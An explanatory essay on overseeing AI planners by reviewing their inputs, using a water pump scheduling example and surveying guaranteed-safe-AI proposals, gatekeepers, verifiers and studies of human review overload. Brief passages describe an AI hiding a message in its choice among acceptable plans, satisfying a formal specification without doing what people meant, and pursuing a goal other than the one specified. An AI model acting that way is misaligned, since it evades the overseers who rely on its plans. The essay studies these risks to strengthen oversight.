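# Reviewing an AI planner's objective, world model and constraints instead of its plans

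## What is a planner given, and what would people check?

Automated planning, a part of artificial intelligence and operations research, uses computers to choose actions. A planner searches possible courses of action and returns the one that scores best according to the inputs people have supplied. Planners route delivery vans, allot telescope time and decide which power stations run in which hour. A language model that breaks an errand into steps and carries them out does a looser version of the same job.

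The objective is a function that scores predicted outcomes, and the planner tries to maximize that score. The world model, which engineers of planning systems usually call a domain model, predicts what follows from each action. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, whatever its score. A safety specification is a formally written set of constraints that defines which effects on the world are acceptable. The planner outputs a plan, which is either a sequence of actions or a rule that gives an action for each situation.

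In one line:

$$\pi^{*} = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim M(\pi)}\big[U(\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to } \tau \in C \text{ for every } \tau \text{ that } M(\pi) \text{ allows}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all possible plans and $\pi$ is one of them. The world model $M$ turns a plan into a probability distribution over outcomes $\tau$, where an outcome is a full record of what happens, actions included. $U$ is the objective, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the predicted outcomes, and $C$ the set of outcomes that meet all the constraints. The planner returns $\pi^{*}$, the plan with the highest expected score among those that stay inside $C$. (Some planners settle for staying inside $C$ with high probability.)

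The real world enters that line only through $M$. The score and the constraints both apply to what the model predicts, so a plan that "meets the pressure limit" is only predicted to meet it.

### A water network as the running example

Suppose a planner schedules a regional water network with 40 pumps and 60 tanks, and each pump is either on or off in each hour of a day. The planner makes 40 × 24 = 960 on-off choices, so there are $2^{960}$ possible schedules, or about $10^{289}$. The example is invented, but its size is ordinary. Derceto (2009), a scheduling software vendor, listed a reference project with 66 pumps and 28 reservoirs at East Bay MUD, a Californian utility.

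The objective is low electricity cost and no unmet demand. One way to write it is

$$U(\tau) = -\,\text{electricity cost}(\tau) - \lambda \times \text{unmet demand}(\tau)$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of money the utility would spend to avoid leaving one cubic metre of demand unmet. Somebody has to choose that number. Electricity prices vary over the day, so a good schedule tends to fill tanks while power is cheap and draw them down while it is dear.

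The world model is a hydraulic model, and *Polyhedral Relaxations for Optimal Pump Scheduling of Potable Water Distribution Networks* (Tasseff, Bent and colleagues, 2022) sets out a standard version. The flow into each junction must equal the flow out. A tank's volume in the next period is its present volume minus its outflow over the period, $v^{k+1} = v^{k} - \Delta t\, q^{k}$. Friction in a pipe reduces "head" (pressure and elevation together, expressed as a height of water) in proportion to the flow raised to the power 1.852, so doubling the flow multiplies the loss by about 3.6. For each pump, three constants describe how much head it adds at a given flow.

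The constraints are limits on pressure and tank level. Tasseff and colleagues also require each tank to end the day at least as full as it began, since otherwise the planner could save money by draining the tanks and leaving them to be refilled the next day. They write the physics as constraints too, which is normal in mathematical programming, but they keep these separate from the operational limits. A reviewer needs that separation because whether the friction equation is right depends on how pipes behave, while the lowest acceptable pressure depends on what the utility and its customers want.

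The same requirement can be written into the objective or set as a constraint. *Marginal energy intensity of water supply* (2021), which also searches for cheap pump schedules, applies a penalty in the score when pressure falls below 20 pounds per square inch or a tank ends the day lower than it started. A large enough saving on electricity can outweigh a penalty but not a constraint, so two utilities that want the same things could give their planners different inputs and get different schedules back.

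No planner tries all $10^{289}$ schedules. Some use mathematical bounds to rule out huge groups of them at once, while others start with random schedules and combine them to produce better ones. Tasseff and colleagues point out that the second kind of method doesn't guarantee the best schedule, and often doesn't guarantee one that respects the limits. But it is easy to check a finished schedule against written limits by running the hydraulic model once and comparing the predicted pressures and levels with the allowed ones.

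### Reviewing inputs and reviewing plans

Input review means that people check the objective, world model and constraints before planning starts. Plan review means that people check the plan before anyone carries it out.

For the water network, a plan reviewer gets a table of 40 rows and 24 columns filled with "on" and "off". An input reviewer gets the tariff, the value of $\lambda$, 120 pump constants, the upper and lower level of each tank (another 120 values), the pressure limits, and a description of every pipe. The input reviewer therefore has a lot to read, most of it about the pipes.

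Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether those requirements are the right ones. Suppose the requirements call for at least 20 pounds per square inch at every customer's connection. A program can verify a schedule against that limit in moments, using the model's predictions. It can't determine whether 20 is enough for the top floor of a hospital on a hill, so someone who knows the hospital has to judge that. Validating the world model means comparing its predictions with readings from each gauge in the network.

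In input review, machines verify each plan against the inputs, and people validate the inputs. Several AI safety proposals rely on this division of labour.

Input review does not quite fit the usual idea of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when needed. It also includes a slower, "systemic" kind, in which designers watch aggregate behaviour and then retrain or redesign the system. Both kinds start with monitoring, whereas input review puts the main human judgement before there is any behaviour to monitor.

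Some software developers already tend toward this approach. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at one large company. They found developers setting limits before a task, agreeing an approach with the agent, occasionally watching it work, and reviewing the result afterwards. One participant wanted to go much further, suggesting that people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the specification and the test cases. In the water example, the utility would approve the limits and the hydraulics and never read a schedule. The participant's condition is demanding, because the tests would have to capture everything the product's designers wanted.

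### Why people would rather check the inputs

Inputs mostly change slowly, and planners reuse them. A pump's constants stay the same until someone replaces or refurbishes the pump, and the same pressure limits apply to every schedule for years. New plans arrive much more often. Derceto's software computes a pumping strategy for the next 24 to 48 hours and updates it every half hour, according to World Pumps' *Suez Environnement acquires Derceto*. One utility that uses related software reports in its newsletter, *Strides in energy efficiency*, that its control room gets a complete pump and valve schedule every 30 minutes for a system with about 80 reservoirs. At that rate, the example network would get 48 schedules a day, or 17,520 a year, and a person who read every entry would read 46,080 entries a day.

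Demand forecasts are an exception to the claim about slow change. They are part of the world model, and the same software refreshes them continually, along with the tariffs. People can't approve each forecast by hand, just as they can't approve each schedule. They can review the forecasting method, but that is a weaker check.

Plans can also be hard to judge one at a time. Whether pump 17 should run at four in the morning depends on the other 39 pumps, the level in every tank and the price of power at noon. A schedule that looks like a mistake because it fills a distant tank first may be the cheapest safe option, while one that looks sensible may lower the pressure in one suburb at breakfast time. To find out, the reviewer would have to rerun the hydraulic simulation, which means relying on the world model anyway.

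The argument with the most recent evidence is that people who review machine-made work are overloaded. Most of that evidence comes from studies of software agents built on language models. These agents seldom maximise a written objective over an explicit world model, so they are not planners in the strict sense. The studies are evidence about how well people judge long work they didn't produce.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The volume of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.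 The share approved without comment held steady at around half. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, but the researchers caution that reversals miss many kinds of defect and that a surge in volume dilutes the rate. The study is therefore good evidence that human review declined, but it leaves unclear whether the decline did harm.

Code reviewers report strain. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among respondents who had worked before AI-written code arrived, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier; 56% felt more drained by reviewing. Handing some of the work to AI reviewers was not associated with less difficulty in keeping up, though most people who did so thought the quality of their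 reviews had improved. 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent. These reviewers had partly moved from checking the code to checking its purpose, though no one had set this as policy.

Approval prompts, where an agent stops and asks permission for its next action, seem to fare worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, where the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user had to guess. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight of individual actions as "already showing strain" and notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core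 vulnerability.

People miss errors in short pieces of work too, so volume can't be the whole explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed small Python tasks with a coding agent, one function at a time. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, and participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on average where they fixed the defect and 5.8 where they didn't. More skilled programmers did better, but even the advanced ones resolved only 57% of the defects.

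That experiment only partly supports reviewing a planner's inputs instead of its plans. It shows that people are weak reviewers of plausible output. But the automatic checks were equivalent to written constraints, and every silent defect passed them, so a team that approved the checks and skipped the code would have caught none of those defects.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the closest test of plan review itself. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent that drew up a step-by-step plan for an everyday task, such as booking a flight, and then carried it out in simulation. Letting people edit the plan and step in during execution helped when the plan was flawed, but in some tasks it made a good plan worse. It did not make their trust better match the agent's reliability, and plausible plans misled them.

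None of this shows that people review inputs any better than plans. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, in which participants checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In one task, working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which is about as close as these studies come to showing people the inputs. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. With 12 people per study the estimates are rough, but they give reason to doubt that a clear list of assumptions is enough to make reviews more accurate.

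Good inputs are hard to write. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they often couldn't tell in advance how much detail an agent needed, because requirements that are obvious to an experienced engineer aren't obvious to the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), argues that long use of automation erodes the skills needed for oversight. An engineer who stops reading schedules may, after some years, become worse at judging tank limits. Reviewing the finished plan can still reveal things that nobody thought to write down.

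The case for input review therefore rests mostly on the problems with reviewing plans: there are too many of them, and people judge them badly. Those problems are a reason to want input review to work, but whether it does depends on what a planner does with inputs that are good but imperfect, as all real ones are. When can people check an objective, a world model and a set of constraints, and then safely carry out whatever plan scores best on them?

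## Who has proposed this division of labour, and what does it leave to people?

The main proposals come from AI safety researchers who expect future planners to produce plans that people can't judge unaided. All the proposals separate searching for a plan from deciding what counts as a good one, but they leave people with quite different jobs.

### Separating the planner from its inputs

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), the engineer Eric Drexler argues for an "open agency" in place of a single opaque AI agent that both plans and acts. People supply a goal as a prompt, and generative models, such as language models, draft many plans. Other models criticise the drafts and help people choose. Task agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while separate monitors report on progress. One very capable model could fill several of these roles.

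People still judge plans in this scheme. The planning model has to write each plan out so that other systems can act on it, and Drexler treats a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection.

In December 2022, shortly before Drexler's essay came out, the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published a much more formal design that borrowed the name and several of the ideas. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* divides the work into three stages. The first builds a world model from scientific data and works out what people want. The second uses both to search for a plan, and the third carries it out. The design has a narrow purpose, which is to produce an AI capable enough to end the period in which somebody's badly built AI could cause a catastrophe, without causing one itself.

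The design depends on two main hypotheses. One, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, holds that developers can train a purely predictive model that covers enough of the world for the task, is accurate enough, and is fully understood by a group of people. The group would understand it the way scientists collectively understand existing science, with no single person knowing everything. A version-control system would record who had reviewed each piece of the model, who deferred to whom, and where reviewers agreed to disagree. Every piece could therefore have an expert who vouches for it while nobody understands how the pieces interact.

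The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is about the constraints ("deontic" means having to do with duty and permission). It says that people can find a set of understandable features of the predicted outcomes such that humanity very probably survives if every feature's score stays near zero. Each score is zero at best and negative when something goes wrong. The features would cover much less than a full account of human values, but much more than "don't kill everyone".

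Dalrymple uses hearing as an example. Someone can protect your ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. The features he has in mind involve boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. Limits on these features might rule out deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which happens inside the boundary.

Two further hypotheses are that automated checking can bound how badly a plan might do, and that developers can limit a planner's horizon so that it doesn't lock in the distant future. davidad expects that if any of the four hypotheses is false, the attempt will fail visibly and harmlessly before deployment. That is plausible for the checking, because a checker that can't establish a bound returns none. It is less plausible for the claim that people understand the model. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, participants grew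 more confident in their answers even when they had missed an error, and a committee could likewise be wrong about its own understanding.

davidad concedes that people evaluate formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. But he argues that their informal judgements of outcomes are inconsistent too, and he thinks they are even worse at judging plans. He hopes that good formal descriptions will turn out to be compact, and he is encouraged by Google, where he says at least three people have reviewed every one of several billion lines of code. That precedent looks weaker now. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that any human reviewed fell once AI was writing much of the code.

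### How much would people have to read?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turned the idea into a general framework. It requires a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier, a program that establishes how reliably a system meets the specification according to the model. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where possible it should err towards allowing too many outcomes. It doesn't matter how developers built the AI or whether anyone can interpret it, because the result must pass the verifier.

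The paper ranks world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The definitions of these levels largely determine what people would have to check.

| Level | World model | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | No model to check |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions, since they can't read its workings |
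| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to models that people made, such as published ones |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-made | Everything: experts in the field audit the models in full |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physics | The physical laws and the proof checker |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification alone |

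Safety specifications run from level 0 to level 7.

| Level | Safety specification | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A pool of human judges | Judge the system's safety directly |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Check the wording, but not the interpretation |
| 3 | Formal rules for a few tractable properties | Write the rules by hand |
| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Check the logic, but not the networks |
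| 5 | Rules that AI assembles from parts | Audit every part |
| 6 | Formal rules for comprehensive safety | Write the rules by hand, with great effort |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | Confirm that nothing is missing |

Human auditing is the main difference between level 2 and level 3 world models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a readable program, which they say could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit it.

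In the water network, level 3 means that hydraulic engineers check every pipe description and pump constant. Level 4 would mean deriving pipe friction from the laws of physics, but the exponent in the standard formula comes from fitting measurements. The paper allows a system to mix levels, with strict models of its machinery and looser ones of the people around it. It expresses doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, so it would require the plan to be safe whatever people do within a stated range.

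The framework lets a planner pursue any objective as long as the verifier approves the result, so nobody has to review the objective. In principle this gives reviewers less to read, since a badly chosen objective would make a plan useless but not unsafe. But the specification then has to cover everything people want to protect, because the planner can sacrifice anything left out. According to the paper, a specification also can't include a score without an upper limit, because a planner should be able to satisfy the specification completely and then gain nothing by going further.

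Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a reason to read the model instead of the plan, which is that a readable world model may be easier to create than a readable way of acting. They call this an empirical question, but give the example of chess, whose rules are far simpler than a method for playing it well. In the water network, the schedule for a single day is shorter than the description of the pipes, but a rule that gave a schedule for every possible day would be far longer.

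They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only in a world that can be predicted well enough. This is a good reply, but it shows only that an accurate model can exist. Level 3 also requires that experts be able to audit the model.

Doubts about the model also reduce what a proof is worth. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. The paper points out that a plan proved safe over $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

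$$(1-\epsilon)^{n}$$

For an hourly pump schedule with $\epsilon = 0.001$, that guarantees about 98% for one day and 49% for 30 days. This drop is a reason to verify a system for a short period and let it continue only after verifying it again, an option the paper suggests. Somebody also has to supply $\epsilon$, because the proof can't.

### Proofs in place of plan review

The verifier replaces the plan reviewer. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. The lower levels are kinds of testing, level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. They consider level 9 sufficient where a formal proof exists, since a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof of any length. People then need to understand that program, but not the proof or the AI. Automated planners already come close to this, because they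 can build plans that meet a formal specification by construction.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author, favours a stricter arrangement. A powerful AI would accept only formally stated problems and return only solutions with proofs. A "gatekeeper" would check each proof, which takes little computation, and let a solution affect the world only if its proof was valid. For an AI that controls physical equipment, the problem statement would include the safety criteria.

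Omohundro's example is a machine that makes DNA. A biosafety board, rather than software, would judge which sequences are dangerous to people and draw up a list of permitted ones. The proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. This keeps the formal part small, but the board might get the hard biological question wrong.

A proof that a plan is acceptable still leaves the AI free to choose among acceptable plans. If only one in a billion of the water network's $2^{960}$ schedules met every limit, the AI's choice among them could still convey about 930 bits of information, enough for a hidden message of more than a hundred characters. People who never read schedules would not notice it. Nora Ammann, another co-author, has proposed also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI could then only give the answer or decline to, which would convey at most one bit.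 For the water network, the utility would have to ask for the cheapest schedule, with a rule for breaking ties, and many practical solvers can't prove that they have found it.

### The British programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, has funded work on these ideas through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple wrote the programme's first thesis in early 2024. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

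In November 2025 the programme dropped a planned machine-learning phase, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that the phase would have paid a dedicated team to develop the AI abilities the workflow needed. Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of those abilities would arrive anyway. He already thought he would probably not select any team. The programme would instead extend its toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware and multi-agent systems. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

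By May 2026 Ammann was directing the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18m reserved for machine learning to the tools. She also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and turns to making society more resilient. She writes that as AI agents take over more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to understand and audit carefully. Her programme therefore funds ways to help them do this, including tools that reveal hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

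The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the record is encouraging. Ammann cites a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But software is a favourable case for input review, because people designed the system they are modelling and the model can match it closely. The thesis lists water and wastewater operations among its possible later applications, and these are harder to model closely because pipes corrode and customers change their habits. Success with firewalls would therefore be little evidence that engineers can vouch for a hydraulic model.

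### The reviewers' tasks

| Proposal | Before planning, people | Once a plan exists, people |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | State the goal | Compare plans with help from critics, choose one, and revise it as reports come in |
| davidad | Agree which principles and outcomes to negotiate over; review the model piece by piece; express their wishes in formal terms, with AI help, and approve the result | Read reports on the proposed plan and on where the world is heading without it, then decide collectively whether to deploy |
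| Dalrymple and colleagues | Decide how much risk is acceptable; audit the model (level 3) and each part of the specification (level 5) | Rely on the verifier, on monitors that test the model against events, and on a backup system |
| Omohundro | State the problem and the safety criteria formally; settle questions such as which DNA sequences to permit | Rely on the program that checks proofs |
| Ammann | Write models and specifications together with AI; voice goals and unstated knowledge; audit specifications and assumptions; deliberate about acceptable risk | Follow the work, revise the inputs, and respond when a monitor reports an anomaly |

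Omohundro's version comes closest to having people review only the planner's inputs. In davidad's version, people still make a decision about the plan, but they would base it on reports, and the architecture doesn't specify how they would know that a report covered what mattered.

### Where does the hard thinking happen?

The AI researcher Nate Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), argues that the field is neglecting the danger that an AI's abilities may suddenly become general while its good behaviour fails to keep up. He also argues against Drexler's idea of dividing intelligence into separate services. In his view, if none of the services is truly intelligent, the scheme is irrelevant, and if one of them is, that service contains the whole alignment problem.

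Dalrymple answered this objection in the comments on his post. He accepts that one part, the planner in the second stage, would be that intelligent, but says formal specifications and automated checking would point it at the right target. He also grants that the design bypasses the problem of building an AI that humanity could defer to forever, and that something more ambitious will have to follow.

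Another commenter replied that the central problem comes earlier, in building any system that comes to understand things people don't, and guessed that this would happen in the first stage, while AI was constructing the world model. Dalrymple disagreed. He expects the first stage mostly to consolidate science that people already understand, and to patch a few holes where a clever system could infer that the accepted theory must be wrong. He thinks the engineering, which happens in the second stage, needs ingenuity much faster than a human's.

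Experts who can read the world model already exist if it contains only known science, but if it contains new science, they would have to learn the subject from the AI whose work they are checking. Water networks are an easier case because their hydraulics are old and well tested. New materials are harder, even where the theory is settled. Physicists can't reliably predict from quantum simulations whether a material will be a superconductor, so a usable model would need shortcuts, and somebody would have to vouch for them.

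The blogger tsvibt (2022) makes a more general version of Soares's complaint in *Shell games*, comparing some safety schemes to perpetual-motion machines, whose inventors can always claim that the missing work gets done in whichever part the questioner isn't looking at. The remedy is to ask where new understanding arises, what steers the system, and where human operators have to make judgements. Dalrymple gives fixed answers to these questions, so the criticism doesn't easily apply to his proposal, though the answers may be mistaken.

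One commenter on davidad's post, who summarised part of the plan and saw value in it, named two difficulties that fixed answers don't remove. Finding a plan that provably meets the specification may be as hard as building and aligning a general AI. Any system capable of finding one also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem, because it can find plans that satisfy the formal statement without doing what people meant by it. If Dalrymple is right about where the engineering happens, most of the invention will be in the plan, and reviewers will approve the world model before anyone knows what the planner will invent.

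## If the inputs were right, would the plan be safe?

The case for carrying out a plan that nobody has read depends on four premises:

1. The world model is accurate enough for every plan the planner could return.
2. The objective ranks outcomes as people would.
3. The constraints exclude every serious harm.
4. The planner solves the stated problem and does nothing else.

If the planner is faithful to its inputs, its plan meets the constraints in every outcome the model allows, and no other plan that does so has a higher predicted score. If the model is also accurate, events will turn out much as it predicts. If the constraints are also complete, nobody will be seriously harmed, and if the objective is good, people would not have much preferred a different plan. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise.

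For the objective to be right, it must capture the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order, because the planner averages over uncertain outcomes. Suppose a pump schedule saves $100 but carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of an outage. If the objective counts an outage as a $10,000 loss, the planner will choose the schedule, because the expected loss is only $10, but if it counts an outage as a $1 million loss, the planner will reject the schedule. Both objectives rank the outcomes in the same order, with a cheap day best, an expensive day next and an outage worst.

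People can't tell from reading the inputs whether the planner is faithful to them, because that depends on the planner. If the inputs were perfect, the planner's faithfulness would be the only thing left to check.

### Does the planner solve the stated problem?

For some planners, people can be nearly certain that the plan is the cheapest one possible under the inputs given. Many scheduling programs use a method called branch and bound. The solver splits the possible schedules into groups, say those with pump 17 on at four in the morning and those with it off, and keeps splitting. For each group, it computes a lower bound, a cost that no schedule in the group can go below. Once it has found a schedule that costs $1,000, it can discard any group whose bound is $1,020 without checking the schedules in it. It stops when no remaining group could contain a cheaper schedule than the best one found.

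Rules of thumb, or heuristics, decide which group to split next and suggest schedules to try. A bad heuristic can make the solver very slow, but it can't make the answer wrong as long as the solver checks each suggestion against the constraints. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about SCIP, an open-source solver. This is attractive for safety because a powerful AI could supply the heuristics without anyone having to trust it.

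In practice, most solvers work with rounded numbers and allow tiny violations of the constraints. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) rechecked SCIP's decisions in exact arithmetic and found the overwhelming majority correct. In a typical solvable problem, fewer than ten decisions couldn't be verified. Some of these were real mistakes, where the solver had discarded a group because of a solution that slightly violated the constraints. A water utility could accept errors that small, but they mean the result isn't a proof.

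The newest version of SCIP has an exact mode that can solve linear problems without rounding and write a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. Hojny and colleagues consider SCIP itself too complex to verify formally at present, but there is a formally verified checker for the certificates. The exact mode was around ten times slower than the default and solved 161 test cases within two hours each, compared with 342 for the default. Pipe friction isn't linear, so a water utility would have to approximate it with straight-line pieces, and the certificate would apply only to the approximation.

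In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) do something similar for planners whose actions have fixed effects and costs. Besides the plan, their planner describes a set of pairs, each made up of a situation and the cost of reaching it. It then proves that the set contains the starting situation at zero cost, that no action leads out of the set, and that the set contains no goal at less than the plan's cost. Everything reachable must therefore be in the set, so no cheaper plan exists.

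Certificates also exist for problems where actions have uncertain effects, but large problems are hard to certify. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, certified 396 of 447 test problems, but their method usually ran out of time above ten million states. The example water network has $10^{60}$ states even if each of its 60 tanks has only ten possible levels. The paper's software also builds the full table of states from a compact description, and nobody has verified that step. This matters for input review because people would read the description, while the certificate covers the table.

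A utility that can't prove its schedule is the cheapest can still run it through the hydraulic model and confirm that it meets every limit. Meeting the limits is the more important half of faithfulness for safety, since a schedule that costs 5% too much is wasteful but not dangerous. But finding a good schedule also matters for safety when people have written a safety concern into the objective. The example network's objective penalises unmet demand, so a planner that searches badly could leave customers without water while respecting every constraint.

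### Undeclared inputs

Learned planners often search by sampling. They draw a batch of action sequences, score them with the world model, draw new ones that resemble the best, and repeat until the computing budget runs out. They compute no bounds, so whatever guides the sampling also influences which plan they return.

*IMWM* (2026) tested how much this matters by giving such a planner the true dynamics in place of its learned model. Under the same budget, the planner barely improved, and it did worse on one task. Its remaining failures came from the search, because its predictions were already correct. A planner that combined a learned world model with a learned "intuition model" did better than the one with perfect predictions. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) starts its search from a learned distribution of actions that resembles its training data. These additions make planners more useful, but the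 plan then depends on a component outside the objective, world model and constraints, so people could approve all three without reviewing that component.

A plan from either system still has to score well on the declared inputs, but an AI trained to produce plans directly might not use those inputs as intended. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI may fail to adopt a goal even when its developers specified it correctly, citing theory and examples from existing systems. Suppose a utility trains a neural network to schedule pumps during years when power was always cheapest at night. The network could have learned to pump when power is cheap or to pump at night, and its record would look the same either way. The difference would appear only when the utility entered a tariff with cheap solar power at noon.

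Checking a schedule against the constraints works regardless of what the network learned, but it doesn't cover what an AI does while it plans. A solver affects the pumps only through the schedule it returns, whereas an agent that can run programs or send messages during planning has other effects. The world model predicts the consequences of the finished plan, not these effects.

Even a perfectly faithful solver has to make choices that nobody specified. Its choice among acceptable plans could carry a hidden message, but it also has more ordinary effects. Suppose two schedules cost the same, but one lowers the morning water pressure in an eastern suburb and the other lowers it in a western one. Solvers usually break ties by a fixed procedure, so the eastern suburb might have weak showers every day. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) concludes that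 nobody can claim such a decision is fair without controlling how the solver breaks ties.

A solver may also return a plan that only nearly ties for best. In their tests on nonlinear problems, Hojny and colleagues count a problem as solved once the solver's best solution is within 0.01% of its bound on the best possible value. On a daily electricity bill of $10,000, that tolerance would let the solver return any schedule within about a dollar of the best.

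### What does a small error in the model cost?

A planner's faithfulness doesn't help if its world model is slightly wrong. The essay *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* argues that an AI might even notice that its model differs from the world and keep optimising for outcomes in the model.

A standard result, the simulation lemma, bounds how much errors in the world model can change a plan's expected total reward. Suppose the plan has $H$ steps. At each step, the system is in some state $s$ and the planner takes an action. The model $\hat P$ gives a probability for each possible next state, and $P$ gives the true probabilities. The total variation distance between $\hat P$ and $P$ is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Assume that this distance is at most $e$ for every state and action, and that each step earns a known reward between 0 and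 1.

Fix a plan. Let $V_k(s)$ be its true expected reward over the last $k$ steps, $\hat V_k(s)$ the model's prediction of it, and $D_k$ the largest gap between the two in any state. The reward for the current step is the same in both and cancels, which leaves

$$V_k(s)-\hat V_k(s)=\sum_{s'}\big(P(s')-\hat P(s')\big)V_{k-1}(s')+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\big(V_{k-1}(s')-\hat V_{k-1}(s')\big)$$

The first sum measures the harm from misjudging the next state. Since $V_{k-1}$ lies between 0 and $k-1$, putting a share $e$ of the probability in the wrong place changes the average by at most $e(k-1)$. The second sum carries over errors from later steps and is at most $D_{k-1}$. So $D_k \le e(k-1)+D_{k-1}$, and adding up from $D_0=0$ gives

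$$D_H \le e\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because an early error can put the system in the wrong state for every later step.

The lemma concerns a single plan, but a planner chooses among many. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the plan that is really best and $\hat\pi$ the one that looks best in the model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, split the loss into three parts:

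$$V(\pi^{*})-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^{*})-\hat V(\pi^{*})\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi^{*})-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The outer brackets are each at most $D_H$. The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the best score in the model. The chosen plan therefore loses at most twice the bound for a single plan. The limit on the middle bracket depends on the planner being faithful, and a planner that stops short of the best predicted score adds its shortfall to the loss.

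For constraints, the matching result is the $(1-e)^{n}$ safety bound from Dalrymple and colleagues. With hourly steps the two results give:

| Steps | $e$ | A plan's value is wrong by at most | The chosen plan loses at most | Probability of safety is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (a day) | 0.001 | 0.276 | 0.552 | 97.6% |
| 24 (a day) | 0.01 | 2.76 | 5.52 | 78.6% |
| 720 (30 days) | 0.001 | 259 | 518 | 48.7% |
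| 8,760 (a year) | 0.001 | no useful limit | no useful limit | 0.016% |

A plan can earn at most 24 in a day, so an error of 0.001 loses at most 2.3% of that maximum, and an error of 0.01 loses at most 23%. For a year, the formula gives 38,364, which is more than the 8,760 a plan could earn.

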